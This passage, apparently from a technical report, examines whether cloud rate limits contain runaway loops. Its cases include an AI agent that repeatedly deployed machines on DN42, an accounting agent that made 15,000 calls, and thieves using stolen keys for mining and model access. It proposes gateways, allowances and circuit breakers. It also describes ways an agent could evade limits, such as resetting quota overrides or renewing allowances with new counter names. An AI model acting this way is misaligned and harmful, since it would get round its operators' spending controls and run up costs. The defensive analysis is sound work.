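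The estimated number of launches depends on when the agent made them. If it launched machines at a steady pace and none stopped until the end, the average machine ran for half the period, so the number of launches is twice the machine-hours divided by the length of the period. The machines may have run for less than a full day, because early in the afternoon of May 9 a DN42 member was still wondering whether the agent would submit a formal registration request, so the table includes a 12-hour case. It also includes a case in which machines made up only half the bill.

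| Assumption | Machines launched | Average pace | Share of EC2's refill rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole bill, 24 hours | 253 | One every 5.7 minutes | 1/680 |
| Whole bill, 12 hours | 505 | One every 86 seconds | 1/170 |
| Half the bill, 24 hours | 126 | One every 11 minutes | 1/1,400 |

At five machines per deployment, the agent would have had to deploy its template every 2.5 seconds to match EC2's sustained rate of two machines per second. In the first row of the table, it deployed the template about once every half hour.

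Launches are rarely so evenly spaced, and the throttle responds to bursts. The request bucket for launches holds five tokens, exactly enough for one deployment if CloudFormation requests each machine separately. Two deployments in the same second would have emptied it, but CloudFormation retries throttled requests, so the second set of machines would have been only a few seconds late.

The throttle would have saved only about $2 even if the agent had tried to launch all its machines at the start. About 126 machines running for 24 hours would account for the bill. At one machine per request, EC2 would have taken a minute to accept them all, and the delay would have saved about one machine-hour.

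At the opposite extreme, an agent that launched machines at EC2's full sustained rate would have run up the same bill in 55 minutes. By then it would have had about 6,600 machines with 317,000 vCPUs, which is hard to believe for one person's account.

The vCPU quota is a more plausible limit in this case. The original five machines needed 240 vCPUs, so the account's quota was at least that high if they all ran in one region. The 253 machines in the first row of the table would have needed more than 12,000 vCPUs, far above the quota AWS normally gives a new account. Either AWS had raised the quota, the agent had spread the machines over several regions, or much of the bill was for something else.

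Network traffic could explain part of the bill. AWS has long charged up to 9 cents per gigabyte for data that leaves its network. At that price, sending 20 gigabits per second costs $810 an hour, so eight hours of scanning at the planned speed could cost as much as the entire bill. But the operator blamed the repeated deployments, and there is no published breakdown of the charges. If traffic made up a large share, the agent launched fewer machines than the table suggests, and the throttle mattered even less.

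### The accounting agent

A second case comes from *AI risk and resilience* (Mandiant, 2026), a report by Google's security consultants. The news site Help Net Security covered the report in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026), and *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes the case in more detail.

A global financial-services company used an agent to resolve discrepancies in its accounts. The agent could read and change the company's internal billing databases. Its tool for formatting records failed on a corrupted empty value. The agent kept trying to correct the record and made more than 15,000 API calls in under an hour. The loop involved no attacker, but it cost about $50,000 and disrupted live business transactions.

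The average was at least 4.2 calls per second, more than twice the rate at which EC2 refills its launch buckets. That average is fast for one agent, equal to about 42 agents each making one call every ten seconds. The accounting agent probably sent several calls at once or ran code that did, which fits Churchill's description of each attempt as a burst of calls.

These weren't requests to launch machines, so EC2's launch throttle would not have applied to them. A similar limit on this API would have reduced the damage without ending the loop. At about $3.33 per call, different limits would have had roughly the following effects.

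| Limit on the calls | Most calls in the first hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | More than 15,000 | About $50,000 |
| Burst of 50, refill 5 per second (EC2's general limit on changes) | 18,050 | About $50,000, because the loop rarely or never reaches the limit |
| Burst of 5, refill 2 per second (EC2's limit on launch requests) | 7,205 | About $24,000 |
| One call every ten seconds | 360 | About $1,200 |

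With the launch limit, the loop would have taken a little over two hours to make 15,000 calls. The delay would have helped only if someone had noticed the loop and stopped it before then. The last limit would have prevented most of the damage in the first hour, but it would also have slowed the agent's normal work if that work involved many calls.

Each of the accounting agent's calls also cost more than 30 times the illustrative price of $0.10 for running a small machine for an hour. A request throttle limits the rate of calls regardless of what each one costs.

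### Mining with stolen credentials

People who steal cloud credentials often use them to launch machines that mine cryptocurrency at the victim's expense. The scripts that launch these machines work as the thieves intend, but to the victim they behave like runaway loops.

In 2023, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, described a thief who searched public GitHub code for AWS keys. After finding one, the thief's script examined the account and launched large machines in several regions. It made more than 400 API calls in seven minutes, or about one per second in total. Only some were launch requests, and EC2 throttled each region separately, so on average the script stayed well below the launch limit, although short bursts may have exceeded it.

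Over about five weeks, Unit 42 counted 474 miners that may have been running on machines controlled by the same thief. That is about 13 new miners per day, and EC2 would accept requests to launch that many machines from a single account in seven seconds.

AWS described a faster campaign in December 2025, in which miners were running within ten minutes of the attacker gaining access to an account. The attacker used both ECS and EC2, and created Auto Scaling groups that could grow from 20 to 999 machines.

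EC2's published launch limits would hardly have slowed this attack. They allow an account to launch 1,205 machines in ten minutes at one per request, or 2,200 with batch requests. The customer's launch buckets also normally do not apply to Auto Scaling. The attacker checked the account's EC2 quotas before launching anything, which suggests that the attacker expected the resource quota to be the limit that mattered.

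### Stolen access to AI models

Thieves can also use stolen credentials to run AI models without launching any machines. InfoQ reports that a three-person agency whose AWS bill was normally $10 to $15 a month was charged $14,000 for one day, an average of about $580 an hour. Attackers had taken access keys from one of its EC2 machines and used them to call Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models.

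Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) puts the damage from such attacks at hundreds of thousands of dollars in fraudulent cloud bills. Even a strict throttle on EC2 launches does nothing to stop them. A limit on model calls could help, but only for the account it covers, and Mandiant has seen attackers use proxy servers to pool several accounts with AI providers. Pooling multiplies any per-account limit, just as extra AWS accounts multiply the launch limit.

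### Loops that throttling did slow

The clearest recorded cases of throttling slowing a loop involve programs that read information or repeatedly check existing resources, such as the Azure clients that requested scale-set information too often, and Azure Service Operator under Azure's old limits. In both cases, the throttled programs were not launching unwanted machines.

An incident report can show that a throttle slowed a runaway launch loop only if it gives the times of the launch requests and the number that the provider refused. An AWS customer could get both from CloudTrail, but the accounts of the DN42 case include neither. They report the final bill, which doesn't show whether EC2 refused any requests.

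Incidents that a throttle kept small would rarely be reported. Suppose a parallel script starts launching GPU machines at $50 an hour, and someone stops them all at once after five minutes. At 50 launches per second, the script would have cost about $31,000. EC2's limit on single launches would have kept the cost to about $1,300, provided the quota and the supply of machines allowed that many. With small machines at $0.10 an hour, the throttled loop would have cost less than $3, and the operator might never learn that throttling had kept the bill low.

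Published incidents are a poor guide to how often throttles help, but they show that expensive loops can stay below the launch limit or avoid it entirely.

| Incident | Requests or machines | Pace | Effect of a throttle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DN42 agent, May 2026 | Perhaps 130 to 500 machines, estimated from the bill | One every 1.4 to 11 minutes | Almost none, since the loop was far below EC2's launch limit |
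| Accounting agent, reported September 2026 | More than 15,000 API calls | At least 4.2 per second | EC2's launch limit did not apply; a strict limit on these calls would have reduced the cost |
| Mining with keys from GitHub, 2023 | More than 400 API calls in several regions | About 1 per second | Probably little, since the average was below the launch limit |
| Mining through Auto Scaling and ECS, 2025 | Groups of up to 999 machines | Miners running within 10 minutes | Little, since Auto Scaling launches are normally exempt |
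| Stolen Bedrock access, reported 2026 | Model calls, number not published | $14,000 in a day | None from a launch throttle |
| Microsoft's example of scale-set reads | 2,208 read requests | 2.5 per second | Azure refused requests, but the programs were not launching machines |

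## Ways to turn a throttle into a stop

A rate limit contains a runaway loop only if it eventually refuses every launch, or if a refusal leads a person or program to stop the loop. Customers can lower the rate, put a gateway that tracks machine count or spending in front of the cloud API, or treat throttling as an alarm.

### Lowering the rate

Of the three providers, only Google Cloud documents a way for customers to lower a request throttle. A customer can set a quota below its default, which Google calls a quota override, on the console's Quotas & System Limits page or through the Cloud Quotas API. The *Cloud Quotas API overview* describes this as a way to "add further guardrails", and its sample output shows a Compute Engine read quota lowered from 200 requests per minute to 100.

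Some services don't support overrides, so a customer has to check that Compute Engine accepts one for the regional write quota, which covers launches. Customers can't lower the fixed system limits. Google Cloud's *Cloud Quotas V1 API* lists two safety checks, which block a change that cuts a quota by more than 10 percent or sets it below current usage. Lowering a quota from 600 units per minute to 60 in steps of 10 percent would take 22 changes, but a program can skip the checks.

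Suppose a customer wants to allow ten launch requests per minute. Creating one machine uses 6 units of the write quota, so the customer must set the quota to 60 units per minute. A bulk request also uses 6 units but can create up to 5,000 machines, according to Google Cloud's *About bulk creation of VMs*. The table shows how many machines a loop could launch in an hour, ignoring resource quotas. AWS offers no such quota setting, so the EC2 column assumes the customer enforces the same limit with a gateway.

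| Machines per request | Compute Engine, 1 hour | EC2, 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 600 |
| 100 | 60,000 | 8,200 |
| 1,000 | 600,000 | 8,000, if EC2 refuses requests it can't fill completely |
| 5,000 | 3 million | None, if EC2 refuses requests larger than its bucket |

Google also limits a customer to creating 8,000 machines at the same time. If each takes 30 seconds to create, that reduces the last Compute Engine figure to 960,000 machines an hour. On EC2, the resource bucket allows at most 8,200 an hour, and a loop can nearly reach that by requesting only 14 machines at a time.

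Lowering the request rate works well against loops that launch one machine per request, but it hardly slows loops that launch machines in batches. Even a loop that launches one machine per request creates 4,800 machines in eight hours.

Lowering the write quota also slows cleanup, because deletions count against it. At 60 units per minute, an operator who has stopped the loop needs ten minutes to delete 600 machines. Other programs in the project also share those 60 units, so the setting suits a project that only the agent uses.

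A quota of 5 units per minute might block single and bulk creation entirely, since each request uses 6 units, while still allowing five deletions. Google doesn't document how it handles a request that needs more units than the whole quota, so a customer would have to test this. Resizing an instance group uses only 1 unit, so the customer would also have to deny the agent permission to resize groups.

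The agent must not be able to undo the override. Anyone with the permission to lower a quota can also reset it to the default, and an agent with full access, like the one on DN42, would have that permission. Google's quota adjuster is another risk. It requests an increase when usage approaches a quota, so a loop could trigger a request to raise the limit meant to contain it. The adjuster is available for only some quotas.

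Google Cloud's *Capping API usage* adds that these caps are not designed to limit a project's total spending. Some Google APIs also have a per-user limit. Customers can lower that limit, but they can't add one to an API that doesn't have it. Compute Engine's published rate quotas apply to whole projects.

AWS Support may lower some quotas on request, but AWS doesn't say whether that includes the token buckets that throttle EC2 launches. Microsoft doesn't document a way to lower Azure's limits.

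On AWS and Azure, the customer's own software has to set the slower pace. Accops' *Azure Rate Limiting (AzureRL)* describes such a setting in a product that manages Azure resources. An administrator can cap the product's management requests per minute below Azure's limit. If Azure still throttles the product, the product waits and retries. The cap applies only to that product, so an agent with its own Azure credentials could ignore it.

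### A gateway that counts machines

A gateway is a program that receives an agent's requests and decides which to forward. It holds the cloud credentials, so the agent can't launch anything without the gateway. It can also read each request, so it can count a request for 100 machines as 100 rather than as one.

Azure API Management, Microsoft's gateway product, has the necessary counters. Companies normally use it to protect APIs they offer to others, but they could also put it in front of an internal API for launching machines. Microsoft's *Advanced request throttling with Azure API Management* distinguishes rate limits, which guard against short bursts, from quotas, which control use over longer periods. One of its examples allows ten calls per minute and a million per month.

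A quota can be configured so that it never refills. Microsoft documents a "renewal-period" for the quota, in seconds, and a value of 0 makes the period infinite. A second setting, "increment-count", determines how much each request adds to the counter, and the administrator can calculate it from the request, for example from the number of machines. Once the quota is used up, the gateway returns status 403.

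This comparison of the two kinds of limit uses two examples. The first is the ten-line script, which attempts 100 launches per minute and has an error handler that keeps it going. The second is an agent that tries to launch one machine every ten seconds. The refilling gateway accepts 20 launches at once and 10 per minute after that. The gateway that doesn't refill accepts 30 launches in total, then no more until a person renews the allowance.

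| Loop | Limit | 1 minute | 1 hour | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script | EC2's throttle only | 100 | 6,000 | 48,000 |
| Script | Refilling gateway | 30 | 620 | 4,820 |
| Script | Allowance of 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Agent | EC2's throttle only | 6 | 360 | 2,880 |
| Agent | Refilling gateway | 6 | 360 | 2,880 |
| Agent | Allowance of 30 | 6 | 30 | 30 |

The refilling gateway never refuses the slow agent, which requests 6 machines per minute when the refill rate is 10. The allowance stops the agent after five minutes. The missing tag affects neither gateway, because each counts the launches it has accepted instead of requesting a list from the cloud.

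Unlike a resource quota, which counts machines held, an allowance counts launches. If deleting a machine doesn't restore any of the allowance, it also stops a loop that repeatedly creates and deletes machines. But a healthy program uses up the allowance too. One that replaces ten machines a day would use up an allowance of 30 in three days, and someone would have to renew it. If the company automates the renewal, the allowance becomes a refilling bucket again, with a slower refill.

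Microsoft says that its gateway's rate limiting is never exact and that each regional gateway counts separately. A loop could therefore use one allowance per region. Microsoft also says that quotas use a single global counter, but that the gateway may briefly keep accepting requests after a quota is full if the underlying machines restart.

The customer also has to choose carefully whose requests share a counter. In one of Microsoft's examples, the client names its own counter in a request header. An agent that sent a new name with each request would get a new allowance every time. Tying the counter to the agent's authenticated identity avoids this.

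The gateway has to cover every request that can lead to a launch. An agent that is allowed to edit an Auto Scaling group can cause AWS to launch machines itself, and those launches never pass through the gateway. The gateway can either count an increase in the group's maximum size as launches or refuse such edits.

### Counting estimated cost

At the illustrative prices, an allowance of 30 machines lets a loop spend $3 an hour on small machines or $1,500 an hour on large GPU machines. A gateway could instead count each launch's estimated cost against the allowance, but that cost depends on how long the machine runs, which nobody knows in advance.

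One solution is to reserve the cost of each machine's maximum lifetime and delete the machine when that time is up. With an allowance of $100 and a lifetime of 24 hours, a small machine reserves $2.40 and a large one $1,200. The ten-line script could launch 41 small machines before the gateway refused the next, and no large ones. If a machine ends early, the gateway returns the unused part of its reservation to the allowance. The total bill for running these machines stays below $100 even if no one notices the loop, as long as the deletions work.

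This safeguard also blocks some affordable work. If the machines usually run for four hours, the gateway reserves six times what they cost. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) found a similar problem with AI agents' spending on language model calls. The default estimator in Khan's software reserved four to six times the actual cost. A more accurate method reserved about the actual cost but took one to two seconds per call, a delay that would matter little for most machine launches.

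Reserving capacity also keeps simultaneous requests from exceeding the limit. Suppose 25 of the 30 allowed machines are in use and two workers each ask for five more. If the gateway checks both requests before it updates the count, it accepts both and the total reaches 35. *Agent libOS* (2026) explains that a simple check reserves nothing for the request it approves. Its design for software that runs agents instead records the maximum possible use before sending a request. If the outcome is unclear afterward and there is no better measurement, the system counts the maximum as used, so it assumes that a launch whose response was lost did create the machines.

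Khan tested this kind of error with several agents that shared one budget. A counter that let them check at the same time exceeded the cap in all 30 runs, while a properly locked counter never did. With a single agent, a four-line Python counter was enough. Khan also collected 63 confirmed cases of agents overspending, 11 of which involved this error. The cases come from public bug reports, so they can't show how common overspending is.

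Some controls check spending only after it happens. *Persistent Billable State* (2026), on attacks that run up an agent's bill, describes a cutoff at between $0.05 and $0.50 of model use that blocks later calls but doesn't limit the cost of the call that exceeds it. *Agent Contracts* (2026) has the same constraint, because a model's token use (tokens are the pieces of text that providers bill for) is known only once a call is complete. A launch request, by contrast, states the number of machines in advance, so a gateway can refuse a request for 1,000 before any of them start.

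### Allowances that a retry can't renew

An allowance fails if the agent gets a new one each time it restarts. If the allowance is 30 machines per run and the deployment pipeline makes three attempts, a faulty agent can launch 90 machines.

*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that limits an agent's use of model tokens. Trusted software outside the agent divides the job into fixed subtasks and gives each a one-time token budget. The agent can't renew a budget by retrying, changing the plan or taking on a new identity, and it can't get more tokens by adding subtasks. Interrupted subtasks can continue only by drawing on a shared recovery pool, which is not reset during the job.

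For the ten-line script, the subtask "launch twenty workers" might have a budget of 20 machines and a recovery pool of 5. The loop would then stop at 25 machines, however many times the pipeline restarted it. The trusted software would also check the finished work directly instead of relying on the agent's report.

Chen and colleagues report that their design limited total token use under attack and preserved the agents' performance on ordinary tasks. They assume that the agent can't bypass the gateway. These experiments, like Khan's, measured spending on models. Little published evidence covers gateways that count machines. Counting machines should be easier in one respect, since the number is in the request, but machines keep costing money after the agent has stopped.

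### EC2's throttling metrics

EC2 can report an account's requests to CloudWatch, but a customer has to ask AWS Support to turn on these metrics, naming the region. Without them, CloudWatch has no count of throttled EC2 requests on which to base an alarm. AWS then sends the following counts, among others, once a minute:

| Metric | What it counts |
|---|---|
| SuccessfulCalls | Requests that succeeded |
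| RequestLimitExceeded | Requests that exceeded the account's own limits |
| AwsTriggeredRequestLimitExceeded | Requests that AWS throttled because of an operational issue |

An alarm can monitor a single type of request, such as RunInstances, and either notify someone or take an action, like running a program that removes the agent's permission to launch machines.

If the persistent script sends ten launch requests per second, EC2 accepts 125 in the first minute and refuses 475. That far exceeds an alarm threshold of ten refusals, but the alarm would receive its first data only after the script had launched about 125 machines. The script would have launched 245 machines if an automatic action took effect two minutes after the start, or 605 if a person needed five minutes to act.

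These metrics include refusals that the SDK does not show in the program's log, because EC2 counts each attempt when it arrives. But they exclude requests that AWS services make on the customer's behalf, such as launches in an Auto Scaling group. A loop that enlarges such a group would not appear in the RunInstances figures.

Google Cloud's console shows the use of a per-minute quota as an average over the past ten minutes, so a loop that used the whole quota for one minute would appear as 10 percent. Microsoft Compute does not alert customers before it throttles them, and Microsoft refers them to the counts in its response headers.

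### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is code that stops sending requests after a set number of failures. It reacts faster than an alarm because it runs in the program itself:

```python
import cloud
refusals = 0
while refusals < 10:
    try:
        cloud.launch_machine(image="worker-image", size="small", retries=0)
    except cloud.ThrottledError:
        refusals = refusals + 1
print("stopped after ten refusals")
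```

At ten requests per second on EC2, this script launches five machines in the first half-second and is refused five times in the next. Two more tokens then arrive, so it launches two more machines before another five refusals end the loop. It stops after 1.6 seconds with seven machines, whereas the persistent script would launch 7,205 in an hour.

The retries=0 setting is essential. With retries on, the SDK would hide most refusals from the breaker, which would count only the calls that failed on every attempt. In Boto3, a programmer can turn retries off by setting total_max_attempts to 1, preferably on a separate client used only for launches, so that requests to list or delete machines are still retried. The disadvantage is that a single dropped connection now also makes a launch fail. AWS advises EC2 programmers to set a maximum number of retries, but doesn't go as far as advising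 them to turn retries off.

Many breakers count consecutive failures and reset to zero after a success. Once the EC2 bucket is empty, this script gets two successes and eight refusals each second, so it never gets ten refusals in a row and such a breaker would never trip. A program meant to run for months should count refusals within a recent period, such as five minutes, because a lifetime total would eventually stop it needlessly.

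Breakers in other software often resume by themselves after a pause. In this example, the bucket would be full again after a five-minute pause, so a breaker that then resumed would allow another seven machines, or about 84 an hour. To contain a loop, the breaker has to keep blocking requests until a person resets it, and it has to store its count where restarting the program won't erase it.

AWS has its own circuit breaker for Auto Scaling. According to *Suspend and resume Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling processes*, AWS can suspend a group that repeatedly fails to launch machines, most commonly after more than 24 hours without a successful launch. The suspension lasts until the customer resumes the group. This is a good example of a stop that requires a person to restart the group, but it catches only groups that launch nothing, and a runaway group's launches usually succeed.

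Customers can use the same feature themselves. Suspending a group's "Launch" process stops the group from adding machines, while the separate "Terminate" process can still remove them. An operator, or a program triggered by an alarm, can therefore halt an Auto Scaling loop without blocking cleanup.

### Loops that never reach the throttle

An alarm or breaker that trips when EC2 refuses requests misses the ten-line script, the slow agent and a single request for 1,000 machines, because EC2 refuses none of them.

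Counting successful requests works better. If the operator never expects more than 20 launch requests in an hour, an alarm on SuccessfulCalls could catch the script within its first few minutes and the agent soon after its twenty-first launch. But this metric counts requests, so the batch of 1,000 would count as 1. The DN42 agent might also have escaped, because 253 machines in 24 hours is about 11 an hour, below the threshold. A daily limit would have worked better for that agent.

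AWS also offers anomaly detection, which learns an account's hourly, daily and weekly patterns and flags deviations from them. It would probably be of little use for a new agent account, which has no pattern to learn.

Alerts on individual events can catch slow loops and large batches. InfoQ recommends them for RunInstances and for CreateStack, the request that creates a CloudFormation stack. CloudTrail records these requests within minutes, whereas billing data can lag by up to 24 hours, so spending alerts often arrive too late. If the DN42 agent created a new stack each time it deployed its template, a CreateStack alert could have reported the first duplicate set of machines when there were only ten machines in total, though someone would still have had to read the alert and act on it.

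### The risk of stopping legitimate work

The main objection to all these measures is that legitimate work also comes in bursts. Karpenter warns its users that ordinary scaling across a large enough set of clusters can trigger EC2's throttle, so throttled requests are weak evidence that something has gone wrong.

Disaster recovery is the hardest case. Suppose a company loses a region and has to start 1,000 machines in another. A recovery program that sends ten single launches per second needs a little over eight minutes on EC2 and is refused nearly 4,000 times. The circuit breaker above would stop it at seven machines. A limit of ten requests per minute would make the recovery take 100 minutes, and an allowance of 30 machines would halt it until someone approved more.

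The recovery program could avoid refusals by launching all 1,000 machines with a few batch requests or by pacing itself at two launches per second. During an outage, though, AWS may throttle even a well-paced program. A breaker would then stop healthy programs when customers most need new machines, unless it checked whether the error message mentioned an AWS operational issue.

The usual advice is to give agents their own accounts, so that strict limits on them don't affect production. AWS lists separate quotas and request limits among the benefits of multiple accounts, and InfoQ recommends a dedicated account for each agent workload. The company can then block expensive machine types with a service control policy, which is applied from above the account and which the agent can't change.

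How well a separate project or account restrains an agent depends on the provider. On Google Cloud, the agent's project can have a lower rate quota while the production project keeps the default. A separate AWS account starts with the full default throttle, so restricting the agent further requires a small vCPU quota or a gateway. A separate paid Azure subscription likewise gets the same default limits.

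Separate accounts don't solve the problem when recovery is the agent's own job. An agent that has to be able to start 1,000 machines in an emergency can also start 1,000 by mistake. The company can keep its everyday allowance at 30 and have a person release the other 970 when a disaster is declared. Recovery then waits for that person, so someone authorized to approve the increase has to be on call.
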